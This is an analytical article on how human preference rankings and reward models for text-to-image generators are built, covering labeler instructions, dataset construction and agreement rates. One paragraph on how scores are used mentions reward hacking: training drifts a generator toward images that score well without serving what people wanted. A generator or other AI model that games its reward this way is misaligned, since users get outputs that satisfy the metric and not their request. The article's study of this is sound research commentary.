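# Human preference rankings for text-to-image models and what they reveal about reward models

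## Rankings, reward models and intended preferences

A text-to-image model, or generator, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Since 2023, developers have relied heavily on human rankings to judge and improve these models. People called labelers rank several images made from the same prompt from best to worst, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict that ranking. The reward model gives any image a score, which developers use in place of human rankings because those are slow and expensive to collect. A company can use the score to compare two generators, choose which image to show a user, or guide the training of its next generator.

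All of this assumes that the score reflects what the reward model's makers wanted people to judge. This assumption can fail at several points between the prompt and the score.

### One prompt, many images

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it, usually over many steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings reproduces the same picture, while changing the seed produces a different one.

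The seed's influence was unclear until *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested 1,024 seeds on two generators, producing some 46 million images. The prompt left a great deal to chance, and the seed influenced an object's position in the frame, its size and its apparent distance. Some seeds tended to produce grayscale images whatever the prompt. When the researchers swapped seeds partway through denoising, the content still followed the initial noise.

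*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer generators such as SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell] produce surprisingly little visual variation when sampled repeatedly from the same prompt. A labeler comparing two samples from such a model may see little difference between them.

### Why older measures did not settle which image people prefer

In 2023 the standard automatic measure was still the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to judge GANs, an earlier family of generators. The calculation needs a set of generated images and a set of real ones. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, turns every image into a list of features. For each set one computes the mean of those features (m for the generated images, m′ for the real ones) and their covariance (C and C′), treats both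 sets as Gaussian distributions, and measures the distance between the two:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means the generated set resembles the real set more closely.

This formula does not include the prompt. A generator that drew a teapot for "heron" and a heron for "teapot" would get the same FID as one that drew them the right way round. FID also cannot score a single image, so it cannot choose between two candidates. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had this use specifically in mind when they looked for a replacement in *ImageReward*. The older Inception Score also ignores the prompt. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and when the classes vary across the set.

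Evidence suggests that a generator with a good FID won't necessarily please people. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared images that users had picked with images the same users had passed over, and found no significant difference in either FID or Inception Score. They suspect that classifiers of this kind rely on texture more than shape and therefore miss errors such as a misplaced limb. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank images from nine generator configurations, and the ranking by FID was nearly the reverse of the human one. They guess that this is because of a setting called the guidance scale. High values give vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like the everyday photographs in the reference set.

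Another measure, the CLIP score, takes the prompt into account. CLIP is a model trained on captioned images from the web. It converts a text and an image into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the two. But *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that images from two generators got higher CLIP scores than real photographs paired with their own captions, although human judges thought the real photographs matched best. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) adds the prompt to the Fréchet distance, so that the measure reflects whether images match their prompts. It is still a distance between distributions, however, so it can't score a single image.

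### From rankings to a reward model

A ranking orders several images for one prompt from best to worst. A comparison is the smallest case and records which of two images for the same prompt the labeler preferred, or that they tied. Any ranking can be split into comparisons. A ranking of k images with no ties yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so four images yield six and nine yield thirty-six.

Comparisons are easier to give than absolute marks, but they don't show whether any of the images is good, since the best of four bad images still comes first. They also don't record the labeler's reason. If image A has the right number of birds and prettier light than image B, and the labeler picks A, the ranking doesn't show which advantage decided the choice. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) see this as a structural problem, because the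 two images often differ in style, visible errors and how well they match the prompt, all at once, so a model can predict many choices from looks alone.

A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. It is trained on many comparisons to score the preferred image higher than the rejected one. Most versions use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same model. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) gives an example in which four reward models assign the same portrait scores of 0.79, 20.52, 0.30 and 9.23.

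The term has a wider sense too. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, apply it to any scoring function for images, including CLIP and predictors of beauty that never see the prompt. The narrower sense, a model fitted to human choices, covers six public efforts that come up again and again:

- In March 2023 Wu and colleagues published the Human Preference Score (HPS), which they trained on choices that users of a Discord server had made among images from their own prompts, 25,205 prompts in all.
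- ImageReward followed in April 2023, with Xu and colleagues hiring and training labelers to rank images for 8,878 prompts under written criteria.
- Pick-a-Pic, from May 2023, is a collection of more than half a million comparisons that Kirstain and colleagues logged through a web application where people typed prompts and clicked on the image they liked better; PickScore is the reward model they trained on it.
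- In June 2023 Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, brought out the dataset HPD v2, with 798,090 choices and with user prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten to remove many style words, along with the reward model HPS v2.
- The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) dates from May 2024, and for it Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, had labelers judge each pair separately on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality.
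- HPSv3 appeared in August 2025 with a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons, HPDv3, to which Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, added newer generators and high-quality real photographs.

Companies hold larger collections of preference votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between images from two generators.

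### What people use the score for

The first use of a reward model is to compare generators. Researchers can run each generator on the same prompts and average the reward model's scores for its images. Alternatively, they can use the reward model to pick the winners of many pairwise matches and compute an Elo rating for each generator from the results, as in chess. Arena computes its leaderboard this way from visitors' votes, and Kirstain and colleagues tested whether PickScore could reproduce such ratings without human votes.

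A score can also be used for best-of-n selection, in which the generator makes n images for a single prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues chose from as many as 64 images, and Kirstain and colleagues chose from 100. Abdel Magid and colleagues study a variant that keeps a single image and adjusts its starting noise to raise the score. Both methods leave the generator unchanged.

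Wu and colleagues developed an early method for training a generator with preference scores. They used HPS to sort generated images into good and bad, put "Weird image." in front of the bad images' captions, and fine-tuned the generator on both groups. When generating new images, they used the same words as a negative prompt to steer the generator away from bad images. Later methods use the score more directly, updating the generator so that its images receive higher scores.

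A flaw in the reward model matters more in some of these uses than in others. Averaging over thousands of prompts dilutes an occasional odd score but does not remove a consistent bias. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring image, so an image that the reward model badly overrates has a good chance of being the one the user sees. Training keeps optimizing for the reward as long as it runs, so the generator can drift toward images that score well without serving the intended preference, which is known as reward hacking.

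### Subject, framing and style

In the prompt "a watercolor of a heron, seen close up from below", the subject, or what the image shows, is a heron. The framing, which covers the viewpoint, the distance and the arrangement in the frame, is close up and from below. The style, which covers the medium and manner of depiction, is watercolor.

A generator can get any one of these wrong and the other two right. A photograph of a heron towering over the viewer has the wrong style. A watercolor of a heron at eye level on the far side of a lake has the wrong framing. A watercolor of a gull towering over the viewer has the wrong subject.

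Researchers have paid more attention to subject and style than to framing. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) tested prompts of the form "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE" and reported that changing the seed slightly altered the composition, which means the framing came from the random noise. When Xu and colleagues sorted the words of users' prompts, they had classes for content, style and "function" words such as "8k" and "highly detailed", but none for viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues split framing between two of their dimensions. They count composition and depth of field as aesthetics, along with style, and the positions of objects as part of the match with the prompt.

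Framing is hard to classify because its role depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a view from below, the viewpoint is part of prompt adherence, which is how well the image shows what the prompt asks for. If the prompt is only "a heron", every viewpoint satisfies it, and a labeler who prefers the close view is expressing a taste. The same is true of style. An overall ranking mixes the two cases, and so does a reward model trained on it.

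### Intention, instructions, choices and reward

Training a reward model on human preferences involves at least four things, which can differ from one another. The intended preference is the ordering of images that the makers of the reward model want it to reproduce. The stated criteria are the qualities given in the written instructions for labelers to judge by. The third is the choices that labelers actually make, and the fourth is the learned reward, the function that training produces from those choices.

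Anyone with the documents can read the criteria and count the choices, and a reward model can be queried with any image. The intended preference is harder to establish because it mostly has to be inferred from what the makers write about their aims, and those aims differ. Pick-a-Pic told users to "Click the image you personally prefer". These users had written the prompts themselves, and Kirstain and colleagues stress that such a user has an idea in mind which the prompt may express only in part. ImageReward relied on outside labelers who applied common standards to other people's prompts. A reward model could serve one of these aims well and the other poorly.

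Something can be lost or added each time one of the four gives rise to the next. Instructions usually fall short of the intention by leaving something out. The ImageReward document requires an image to match the user's text, but its scale for that match describes the top mark in terms of objects and their properties. An eye-level watercolor of a heron contains the right object with the right properties, so a labeler could follow the scale exactly and give full marks to an image that ignores "from below".

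Labelers may also apply criteria that the instructions never mention. Mannering and colleagues asked people to rank faces by image fidelity or quality. Some of the faces were real photographs, which the researchers took to be of comparable fidelity. Even among these, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive.

A reward model may not receive all the detail that the labeler saw. HPS v2 takes in images at 224 by 224 pixels, according to Wu and colleagues, but many of the images in its dataset are 512 by 512. Shrinking them leaves about a fifth of the pixels. If a malformed finger decided the labeler's choice, the flaw may no longer be visible in the version used to train the model.

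The usual test of a reward model measures how often it picks the same image as the labeler on comparisons held out of training. This checks only whether the model has learned the labelers' choices, not whether those choices reflect the preferences the ranking was meant to capture. A model that perfectly predicted the choices of participants in the face experiment would also have learned their preference for attractive faces, and the test would count that as a success.

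## Writing the instructions for labelers

A labeler choosing between two imperfect images needs a way to decide which fault is worse. Suppose the prompt asks for a close view of a heron, and one image shows a heron with a deformed wing while the other shows a heron far across a lake. The prompt doesn't settle which image is better, so unless the instructions include a rule for such cases, each labeler decides alone. Xu and colleagues wrote several pages of rules for ImageReward, while Kirstain and colleagues gave the users of Pick-a-Pic a single line. The instructions for HPD v2 and HPSv3 are somewhere in between.

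### What labelers have to judge

Xu and colleagues name adherence to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness as their three criteria. They explain the first two mostly through examples of failure. An image fails on adherence if the prompt asks for a cat dressed as Napoleon and there is no cat, or asks for a little girl at a sewing machine and there are many girls. It fails on fidelity if Spider-Man has more than two legs, a unicorn has more than one horn, or someone eats noodles by hand instead of with utensils. The noodle picture may have nothing malformed in it, so "fidelity" here also covers how the researchers expect the world to look. Harmlessness rules out images that are pornographic, violent or denigrating, or that cause psychological discomfort.

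Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues define adherence more broadly to include the relationships between objects. The document for labelers leaves relationships out and gives examples only of missing objects and wrong properties.

Before ranking the images, the labeler rates each one from 1 to 7 on adherence, fidelity and overall quality. For harmlessness, the labeler only ticks boxes for problems such as sexual or violent content. Beauty has no separate scale, but the top fidelity rating is for "beautiful and coordinated pictures" without errors, and the bottom rating is for an obvious error that seriously spoils the picture's beauty or coordination. Mannering and colleagues consider ImageReward the dataset whose instructions focus least on personal preference or aesthetics. That description fits the three main criteria, but labelers who used the fidelity scale as written were also rating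 beauty.

In Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues ask users only to click the image they prefer, without listing qualities to judge. Users can also declare a tie if they have no strong preference.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues ask labelers to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and then divide the task into prompt adherence and image quality. Universal and personal appeal can conflict. A labeler who loves dark, grainy pictures but knows that most people don't gets no guidance on whether to follow their own taste or the majority's.

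In the HPSv3 guideline, printed in their supplement, Ma and colleagues ask labelers to weigh "detail finesse, chipping, text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions" and choose the image they prefer. They also tell labelers to ignore image size and not to "only consider the text and image correlation". The English looks like a rough translation. "Chipping" may refer to broken or distorted objects, and "text" could mean either the prompt or lettering in the image.

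### Which quality wins

A list of criteria is enough when one image is better on all of them. Ranking is harder when the criteria conflict, and only ImageReward and HPD v2 have explicit rules for this.

In ImageReward, fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh adherence. Xu and colleagues allow an exception for an image that clearly matches the prompt better, falls only slightly short on the other two criteria, and stays out of "sensitive areas". Their example of a sensitive area is an error in a person's body. Two more rules deal with narrower cases:

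- When two images match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, the labeler puts the one more likely to harm the user lower, and marks a tie if that is unclear.
- Repeated generation, where the generator draws part of the scene again and again, counts as a milder failure of fidelity. A more realistic image that matches the prompt about equally well still belongs at least one step higher.

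When the rules don't settle a case, Xu and colleagues tell labelers to use their best judgment, under the heading "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?" Personal preference therefore decides borderline cases even in the dataset with the most extensive rules of the four.

The ranking form also limits how labelers can compare images. They drag the images into five slots from best to worst, and they can't submit an order that is inconsistent with the marks they earlier gave each image on its own. Xu and colleagues don't specify which marks count. It is probably the overall mark, because one image can score higher than another on fidelity but lower on adherence, so no order could always agree with both. Each slot holds at most two images, so labelers can tie two images of similar quality but not three. If three are equally good, the labeler has to place one higher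 or lower, and the dataset then records preferences that the labeler didn't have.

Wu and colleagues also tell labelers to put the look of an image ahead of its match to the prompt. Labelers should rank image A above image B if A is more appealing and has higher fidelity, or if B is badly distorted and blurred, even when B matches the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head," an image with elf ears in place of the horns ranks above one with severe structural errors, repeated parts and blur. Labelers should go by the prompt only when they find the images about equally attractive, as in the example of a ginger-haired mouse mechanic.

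This is stricter than the ImageReward rule because Wu and colleagues make no exception for an image that follows the prompt much better. Read literally, their rule lets a slightly prettier and cleaner picture beat one that shows far more of what the user asked for. The guidance also contains a mistake in an example with a pair of skis. It describes the second picture as blurred and unattractive, then credits it with excellent fidelity, and concludes that the first should win. The praise must be for the first picture, and a labeler looking at both could probably work that out.

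Neither Pick-a-Pic nor HPSv3 gives labelers an order of priority for the criteria. HPSv3 warns them against considering only how well an image matches the prompt, which makes the match less important, but it doesn't specify how much less.

Other researchers have given priority to how well the image matches the prompt. In *TIT-Score* (2025), which deals with long prompts, labelers first check the large elements that the prompt describes, then the small details once the large ones are right.

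### Conflicting accounts of the HPSv3 instructions

It is hard to tell which instructions the HPSv3 labelers saw. In the supplement, Ma and colleagues print the guideline and then write that labelers assess three dimensions: prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and overall coherence (whether the scene is logical and natural). The guideline doesn't mention coherence, but it does mention artistry, which is missing from the three dimensions, and detail, which could at most come under the "technical execution" that Ma and colleagues include in aesthetic quality. Prompt alignment comes first in the list of dimensions, while the guideline's clearest reference to the prompt is a warning not to rely on it alone.

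The main paper gives the same three dimensions as the later list, but Ma and colleagues add there that they impose "no fixed acceptance standard" because preference is subjective. In the supplement, they describe clear criteria that minimize subjective bias.

The supplement from Ma and colleagues also contains two sample records of labelers' responses, and both read as if the labelers' task had been to tell real images from synthetic ones. The first is for a pair of images from two generators, Hunyuan and SD3. Its entry is "8/9 users (88.9%) correctly identified the image as synthetic", although both images were synthetic. The second is for a real image paired with one from SD3, and its entry is "19/19 users (94.7%) incorrectly identified the real image as synthetic". The count and the percentage don't match, since 94.7% would be 18 out of 19.

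These are most likely ordinary preference votes with the wrong description, since a test for synthetic images makes no sense when both images come from generators. If some labelers did pick the image they thought was real, their choices measure realism, and a reward model trained on them could score photographs higher even when the prompt asks for a watercolor.

Ma and colleagues also contradict themselves about the labelers. They report the labelers' ages and professions in one part of the supplement, but say in another that they did not collect or use information about age or professional expertise. The labelers' choices may still be good. But the stated criteria are normally the easiest part of the process to check, and for HPSv3 an outsider can't tell which version the labelers followed.

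### Where framing goes

None of the four sets of instructions mentions viewpoint or distance, or treats the arrangement in the frame as something a prompt can request. The table shows where a labeler would have to put each part of a prompt like the heron prompt.

| Instructions | Subject | Framing | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Named under adherence, as objects and their properties; malformed objects lower fidelity | Not named; a requested view could count as matching the text, a pleasing one as a "coordinated" picture under fidelity | Only in the answers to frequently asked questions |
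| Pick-a-Pic | Not named; the user decides | Not named; the user decides | Not named; the user decides |
| HPD v2 | In examples only, mostly under adherence | Not named; adherence if the prompt requests a view, otherwise aesthetic appeal | Not named; adherence if the prompt still mentions a style, otherwise aesthetic appeal |
| HPSv3 | Not named; part of the match with the prompt | Not named; part of the match if requested, otherwise aesthetics | Not named as a request; "artistry" and "aesthetics" come closest |

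The ImageReward answer about style covers words from Western culture and artists' styles that a labeler doesn't understand. Labelers had machine translations into Chinese, and Xu and colleagues suggest searching for reference images. They also let a labeler who thinks the unknown words don't affect the marks ignore them and judge the image as a whole. A labeler could then mark an image without checking it against the style in the prompt.

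In HPD v2, ChatGPT removed much of the style wording from prompts before labelers saw them. Wu and colleagues asked it to remove modifiers that have "nothing to do with the main content of the image", with light, image quality and authors among their examples. A prompt about the goddess Isis lost the words "renaissance oil painting" and the names of two artists. Another prompt kept "digital painting" but lost "portrait", one of its few words about framing. Wu and colleagues cleaned the prompts because users often combined contradictory style words, such as "renaissance oil painting" and "realism", which could confuse labelers. As a result, labelers can't reward an image for matching a style that was removed from the prompt.

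Users do ask for particular views. The sample prompts that Ma and colleagues print include a "water ocean texture shot from bird perspective", an underground reactor from a "low viewpoint" and a girl seen from behind. Labelers given such prompts had to decide for themselves whether a wrong viewpoint was a failure to follow the prompt, a matter of taste, or unimportant.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily close this gap. *VisionReward* (2024) breaks the judgment of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions, thirteen of them on composition. These include questions about whether the image is symmetrical, whether the main subject is prominent and whether the background is beautiful. All of them treat composition as a merit of the picture. If a prompt asks for a tiny heron on a distant shore, an image that follows the prompt will score badly on prominence. A requested viewpoint can count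 only under the one question about whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The paper's benchmark has a category called "Angle and Lens" for video prompts but not for still images.

### One prompt and four images

An invented example shows how much depends on the trade-off rule. The prompt is again "a watercolor of a heron, seen close up from below", and a labeler has four images to rank:

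- Image A meets every request, but one of the heron's legs is misshapen.
- Image B is a flawless watercolor of a heron seen from afar.
- Image C is flawless and shows the heron close up from below, but it is a photograph.
- Image D is a striking, flawless watercolor of a flamingo, close up from below.

Under a "fidelity first" rule, image A comes last because it is the only one with an error. The other three are equal on fidelity, so the labeler has to rank them by adherence, and each misses one request. If the labeler counts misses, B, C and D tie, which the ImageReward form wouldn't allow. Most people would probably consider the wrong bird the worst miss and put D third. None of the four sets of instructions specifies whether a wrong distance is worse than a wrong medium, which would settle the order of B and C. With B and C tied, the ranking is B = C > D > A.

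Under "prompt first", A ranks first because it is the only one that meets every request. The others keep their order, so the ranking is A > B = C > D.

The two rankings give opposite results for the three comparisons that involve A and the same results for the other three, including the tie between B and C. So the labeler can judge every fault in the same images the same way and still give the reward model opposite answers in half of the comparisons. "Fidelity first" also ranks a flamingo above a heron with a bad leg, although the user asked for a heron.

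The actual ImageReward rules can produce another order because they make an exception for a clearly better match. A heron matches the prompt clearly better than a flamingo, so A ranks above D if the heron's bad leg is a slight fault. A and B both contain the right bird, so a labeler who sticks to the wording of the adherence scale sees no clear difference in adherence and ranks B higher for fidelity. C ranks above A for the same reason. The ranking is then B = C > A > D.

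A different labeler could take "match the text" to include the viewpoint and the medium. Image A would then match clearly better than the others and come first. A labeler who considers the leg a serious fault would put A last. The "sensitive areas" clause doesn't help much, because its example mentions only a person's body, while the list of problems that labelers tick for each image also includes malformed animals. All three rankings can reasonably be defended under the same instructions.

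The HPD v2 rules rank D above A, because the flamingo is both more striking and free of errors. They are less clear about how D compares with B and C, the two flawless herons. D is more appealing than B and C but no better on fidelity, so the first rule doesn't strictly apply, and the rule about following the prompt is for images of similar appeal. That leaves the labeler with "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which could easily put the flamingo first.

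An instruction to rank by "personal preference" doesn't determine the ranking. A user who wants a poster may choose the flamingo, another who cares about anatomy may reject A, and a third may not notice the leg. Any of the 24 ways to order four images without ties follows the instruction if it is what the person honestly prefers.

### Detailed rules or free choice

Xu and colleagues wrote rules because they doubted that labelers would otherwise judge alike. They thought an individual could easily choose the better of two images, but a group would struggle to arrive at common criteria over a massive number of comparisons. Written criteria also let an inspector call a label wrong and send it back, which is harder when the standard is the labeler's own preference. Wu and colleagues, for example, sometimes hired candidates who disagreed with their checkers but could explain their decisions.

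The published datasets don't prove that rules make labels more consistent, though it seems reasonable that they would. Labelers agreed with each other less often in ImageReward than in HPD v2, although the ImageReward rules are longer. But the HPD v2 images came from generators of very different quality, which makes many of the choices easy, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the rules had. A fair test would give the same images to groups with different instructions. Mannering and colleagues did this for faces and found that attractiveness counted for more when they asked about aesthetic preference than when they asked about fidelity.

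The drawback of rules is that someone has to choose the trade-off. ImageReward treats a malformed body as usually worse than a missed request, and the user who typed "from below" had no say in that choice. The rules also limit what anyone can learn from the data afterwards. If an analyst finds that fidelity outweighs adherence in the ImageReward rankings, this may only show that the labelers followed their instructions, not what people like.

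Kirstain and colleagues object to the approach more generally. They argue that crowd workers have no motivation of their own to select images they prefer, which is why Xu and colleagues had to define criteria for them. Hired labelers also don't know the idea behind a prompt, so they can only guess whether its author cares more about the heron's anatomy or the viewpoint. This is a good argument for asking users if the aim is to predict what users will pick. It is weaker if the aim is to set a standard that doesn't change with each user's purpose, or to mark down harmful images that some users would choose.

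When labelers choose freely, the reason for each choice is also unknown. With written rules, we can at least guess the reason, though the heron example shows how uncertain that guess would be.

Labelers can keep their freedom and still give their reasons if they write their own criteria. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), each labeler writes one or more full sentences, each defining a way the two responses differ, and records for each sentence which response is better or whether they are equal. For the heron, a labeler could write one sentence about the view from below and choose A, then write another about anatomy and choose B. The researchers did the labeling themselves, so it isn't clear how well this would work with ordinary users or hired workers. For MPS, Zhang and colleagues instead used fixed criteria and collected a separate judgment on each.

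Developers also combine datasets that people labeled under different instructions. Ma and colleagues trained the final HPSv3 model on about 1.52 million comparisons, of which 652,000, or 43%, came from their own labeling. Another 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, 120,000 from ImageReward, and 150,000 from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves. A Pick-a-Pic user who likes the view from below may choose image A over image B, while an ImageReward labeler rejects A because of its leg. The reward model can't distinguish choices made under different instructions. Where the instructions conflict, its score is a compromise that depends partly on how many comparisons each dataset supplied.

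## Collecting rankings: prompts, images, labelers and agreement

Much current work still depends on preference datasets from 2023. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) names Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD as the primary source of supervision for fitting generators to human preferences. The researchers who built these datasets chose which prompts to use, which images to show, whom to ask and how to record the answers, and each choice limits what a reward model can learn.

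### Choosing the prompts

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. To stop similar requests from crowding out the rest, they turned each prompt into a vector with a language model and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbors. They then picked prompts one at a time, using a score based on how many of a prompt's neighbors they hadn't yet picked. This gave them 10,000 prompts, and after two months they had valid labels for 8,878. The resulting set is varied but uneven, with 3,360 prompts about people and only 413 about animals, so a reward model trained on it has few examples of animals to learn from.

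In Pick-a-Pic, people typed whatever they wanted to see. Kirstain and colleagues' training set has 583,747 comparisons for 37,523 prompts, from 4,375 people. Wu and colleagues calculate that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of the comparisons.

For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues sorted prompts into 12 categories and matched the proportions to those in JourneyDB, another collection of user prompts. They also used at most 50 images per prompt, whereas the older datasets often have more than 100.

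### What happens when style words disappear

Users also repeat the same style words. In DiffusionDB, 28.5% of prompts contain "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and about 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues thought it unfair to test a generator on such words if they were missing from its training data, which was one reason they had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts for HPD v2. The remaining prompts, about a quarter of those in the training set, are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

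Rewriting the prompts makes many choices between styles a matter of taste, because the prompt may no longer specify a style. If ChatGPT shortens "a heron, watercolor, artstation" to "a heron", the generators also receive the shorter prompt, and each image has its generator's default style.

A reward model trained on many such choices can learn which styles people tend to like. To learn whether a style fits the prompt, it needs examples in which the same watercolor wins under one prompt and loses under another, and removing style words from prompts makes those examples rare. HPS v2 can still respond to style requests, because it starts from CLIP, which had already learned to connect words with looks, and because some prompts kept a phrase like "digital painting". But the preference data probably teach it more about which styles people like in general than about whether an image matches what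 the prompt asked for.

Leaving the prompts unchanged would have had a drawback too. More than a quarter of them contained "artstation", so the reward model would have learned a lot about one kind of digital art and less about everything else.

### Choosing the images

ImageReward reused four to nine Stable Diffusion images per prompt from DiffusionDB. Pick-a-Pic generated new ones with Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues objected that nobody could tell whether a reward model trained and tested on one family of image generators would work on any other.

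The HPD v2 training set has images from four generators: CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The test set adds images from five generators that were not in the reward model's training data. The abstract gives the dataset's size as 433,760 pairs of images, but this is the number of individual images. The training set has 107,515 groups of four, and the test set has 3,700 images.

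Each group in HPD v2 has at most one image from each generator, so the labeler is also choosing between generators. The drawback is that a reward model could predict many of these choices by recognizing the better generator's colors or textures, without judging the particular image. It can't do this when all the images come from one generator, as in ImageReward, but then it learns about a narrower range of images.

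Wu and colleagues also included real photographs from COCO. Ma and colleagues went further with HPDv3 because they wanted the reward model's training data to include an upper limit of quality. From about five million internet images, they kept 57,759 that scored well on a model that rates beauty. They first had to retrain this model because the public version was strongly biased toward oil paintings. A vision-language model then captioned each photograph, and several generators produced images from that caption.

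The photograph has an unfair advantage in such a comparison. The prompt is its caption, so the photograph matches it almost by definition, including any viewpoint the caption mentions. Unlike the generated images, the photograph was also filtered for beauty. If photographs usually win, a reward model may learn to favor a photographic look for its own sake.

HPDv3 isn't an entirely new collection. About 60% of its 1.09 million images come from HPD v2 or from users of Midjourney.

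### Choosing the labelers

Kirstain and colleagues found users through social media and let them judge images generated from prompts the users wrote. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The researchers banned anyone who ran several copies of the application at once or judged images unreasonably fast. They also limited each person to 1,000 interactions, occasionally raising that limit.

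Xu and colleagues hired labelers through a data annotation company. Candidates studied the instructions and took a test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers and with the majority of labelers. Those with low agreement were not hired. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues employed 50 labelers and 7 checkers. Each candidate labeler ranked 300 groups of images, the checkers looked at whether the candidate's first choice was among their own top two, and 61% of the candidates were hired. Wu and colleagues describe the labelers as average people without special training in art, though a table in the same paper lists them as experts. If the 50 labelers shared the training set equally, each ranked about 2,150 groups.

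Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each newly labeled pair of images. To set a standard, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs. Candidate labelers then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set correctly.

Because these entrance tests select for agreement, they exclude careful people with unusual taste as well as people who click at random. Labelers who pass will therefore agree with each other more often than the public would.

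They don't guarantee attention either. In the two sample records that Ma and colleagues print, the fastest answers took 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, which is too short to read a prompt and compare two images unless the prompt is very short. Only one of nine labelers in the first record and three of nineteen in the second had a measured capability score.

Public voting sites let people vote without first passing a test. On Arena, visitors learn the generators' names only after they have voted, according to the press article *You can track the top AI image generators via this new leaderboard*. At the start of June, Arena (2026) had counted 5,367,560 votes on 66 generators. Users write their own prompts, so the prompts are varied but sometimes poor. After analyzing more than four million prompts, Arena concluded that vague or malformed ones add noise to the rankings, and it introduced separate leaderboards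 for categories of prompts.

*Image Generators in the Arena* describes a rival site, run by the testing service Artificial Analysis, that picks two generators at random and supplies the prompt itself. Its voters therefore judge images made from other people's prompts, as ImageReward's hired labelers did. To keep people voting, the site shows them a personal ranking of the generators after 30 votes.

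### What each format records

| Format | Where | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, ties allowed | Pick-a-Pic | One choice or a tie | How much better the winner is |
| One favorite out of four | Midjourney choices in HPDv3 | Three comparisons, all won by the favorite | The order of the other three |
| Four images in order | HPD v2 | Six comparisons from one labeler | Ties between equally good images |
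| Four to nine images in five slots | ImageReward | Up to 32 comparisons for nine images | Ties among three or more images, and differences between images that have to share a slot |
| Two images, 9 to 19 labelers | New pairs in HPDv3 | A majority choice with a confidence value | Pairs without a clear majority, if the developer filters them out |

Rankings yield more comparisons per labeler than pairs do, but comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent. If an HPD v2 labeler mistakenly ranks the best of four images last, three of the six comparisons are wrong. The training set's 645,090 comparisons come from 107,515 rankings, each by one person.

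The slots in ImageReward can also force ties. There are five slots, and each holds at most two images, so a labeler ranking nine images has to put two in at least four of the slots, whether or not those images are equally good. Six images force at least one tie. Xu and colleagues started with 177,304 possible pairs for 10,000 prompts and ended with 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts. That is about 13% fewer pairs per prompt, and ties probably explain most of the drop.

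In Pick-a-Pic, the preferred image stays on the screen and the application replaces the rejected one. A good image can therefore be compared with many others, but the application never compares two images that have already been rejected.

Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats in a pilot: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They report that two images with ties did best on both user engagement and agreement between labelers, but they don't give figures. They didn't try four images with ties, so the pilot can't show whether people prefer pairs or just want a way to say "neither". One would expect a tie button to raise agreement, since people no longer have to guess when two images look equally good.

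### How often people agree

In ImageReward, two labelers agreed on 65.3% of pairs of images, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. Two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%, so even people who knew the rules well disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to explain because a majority should be easier to agree with than another individual. In HPD v2, agreement does rise, from 78.1% between two individuals to 85.0% between an individual and the averaged ranking. Xu and colleagues may have treated ties differently when calculating agreement between individuals and agreement with the majority.

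How much the unequal generators in HPD v2 raise its overall figure is clear from a selection of the results that Wu and colleagues report:

| Images from | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| COCO photographs and GLIDE | 90.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and VQ-Diffusion | 86.9% |
| COCO photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.0% |
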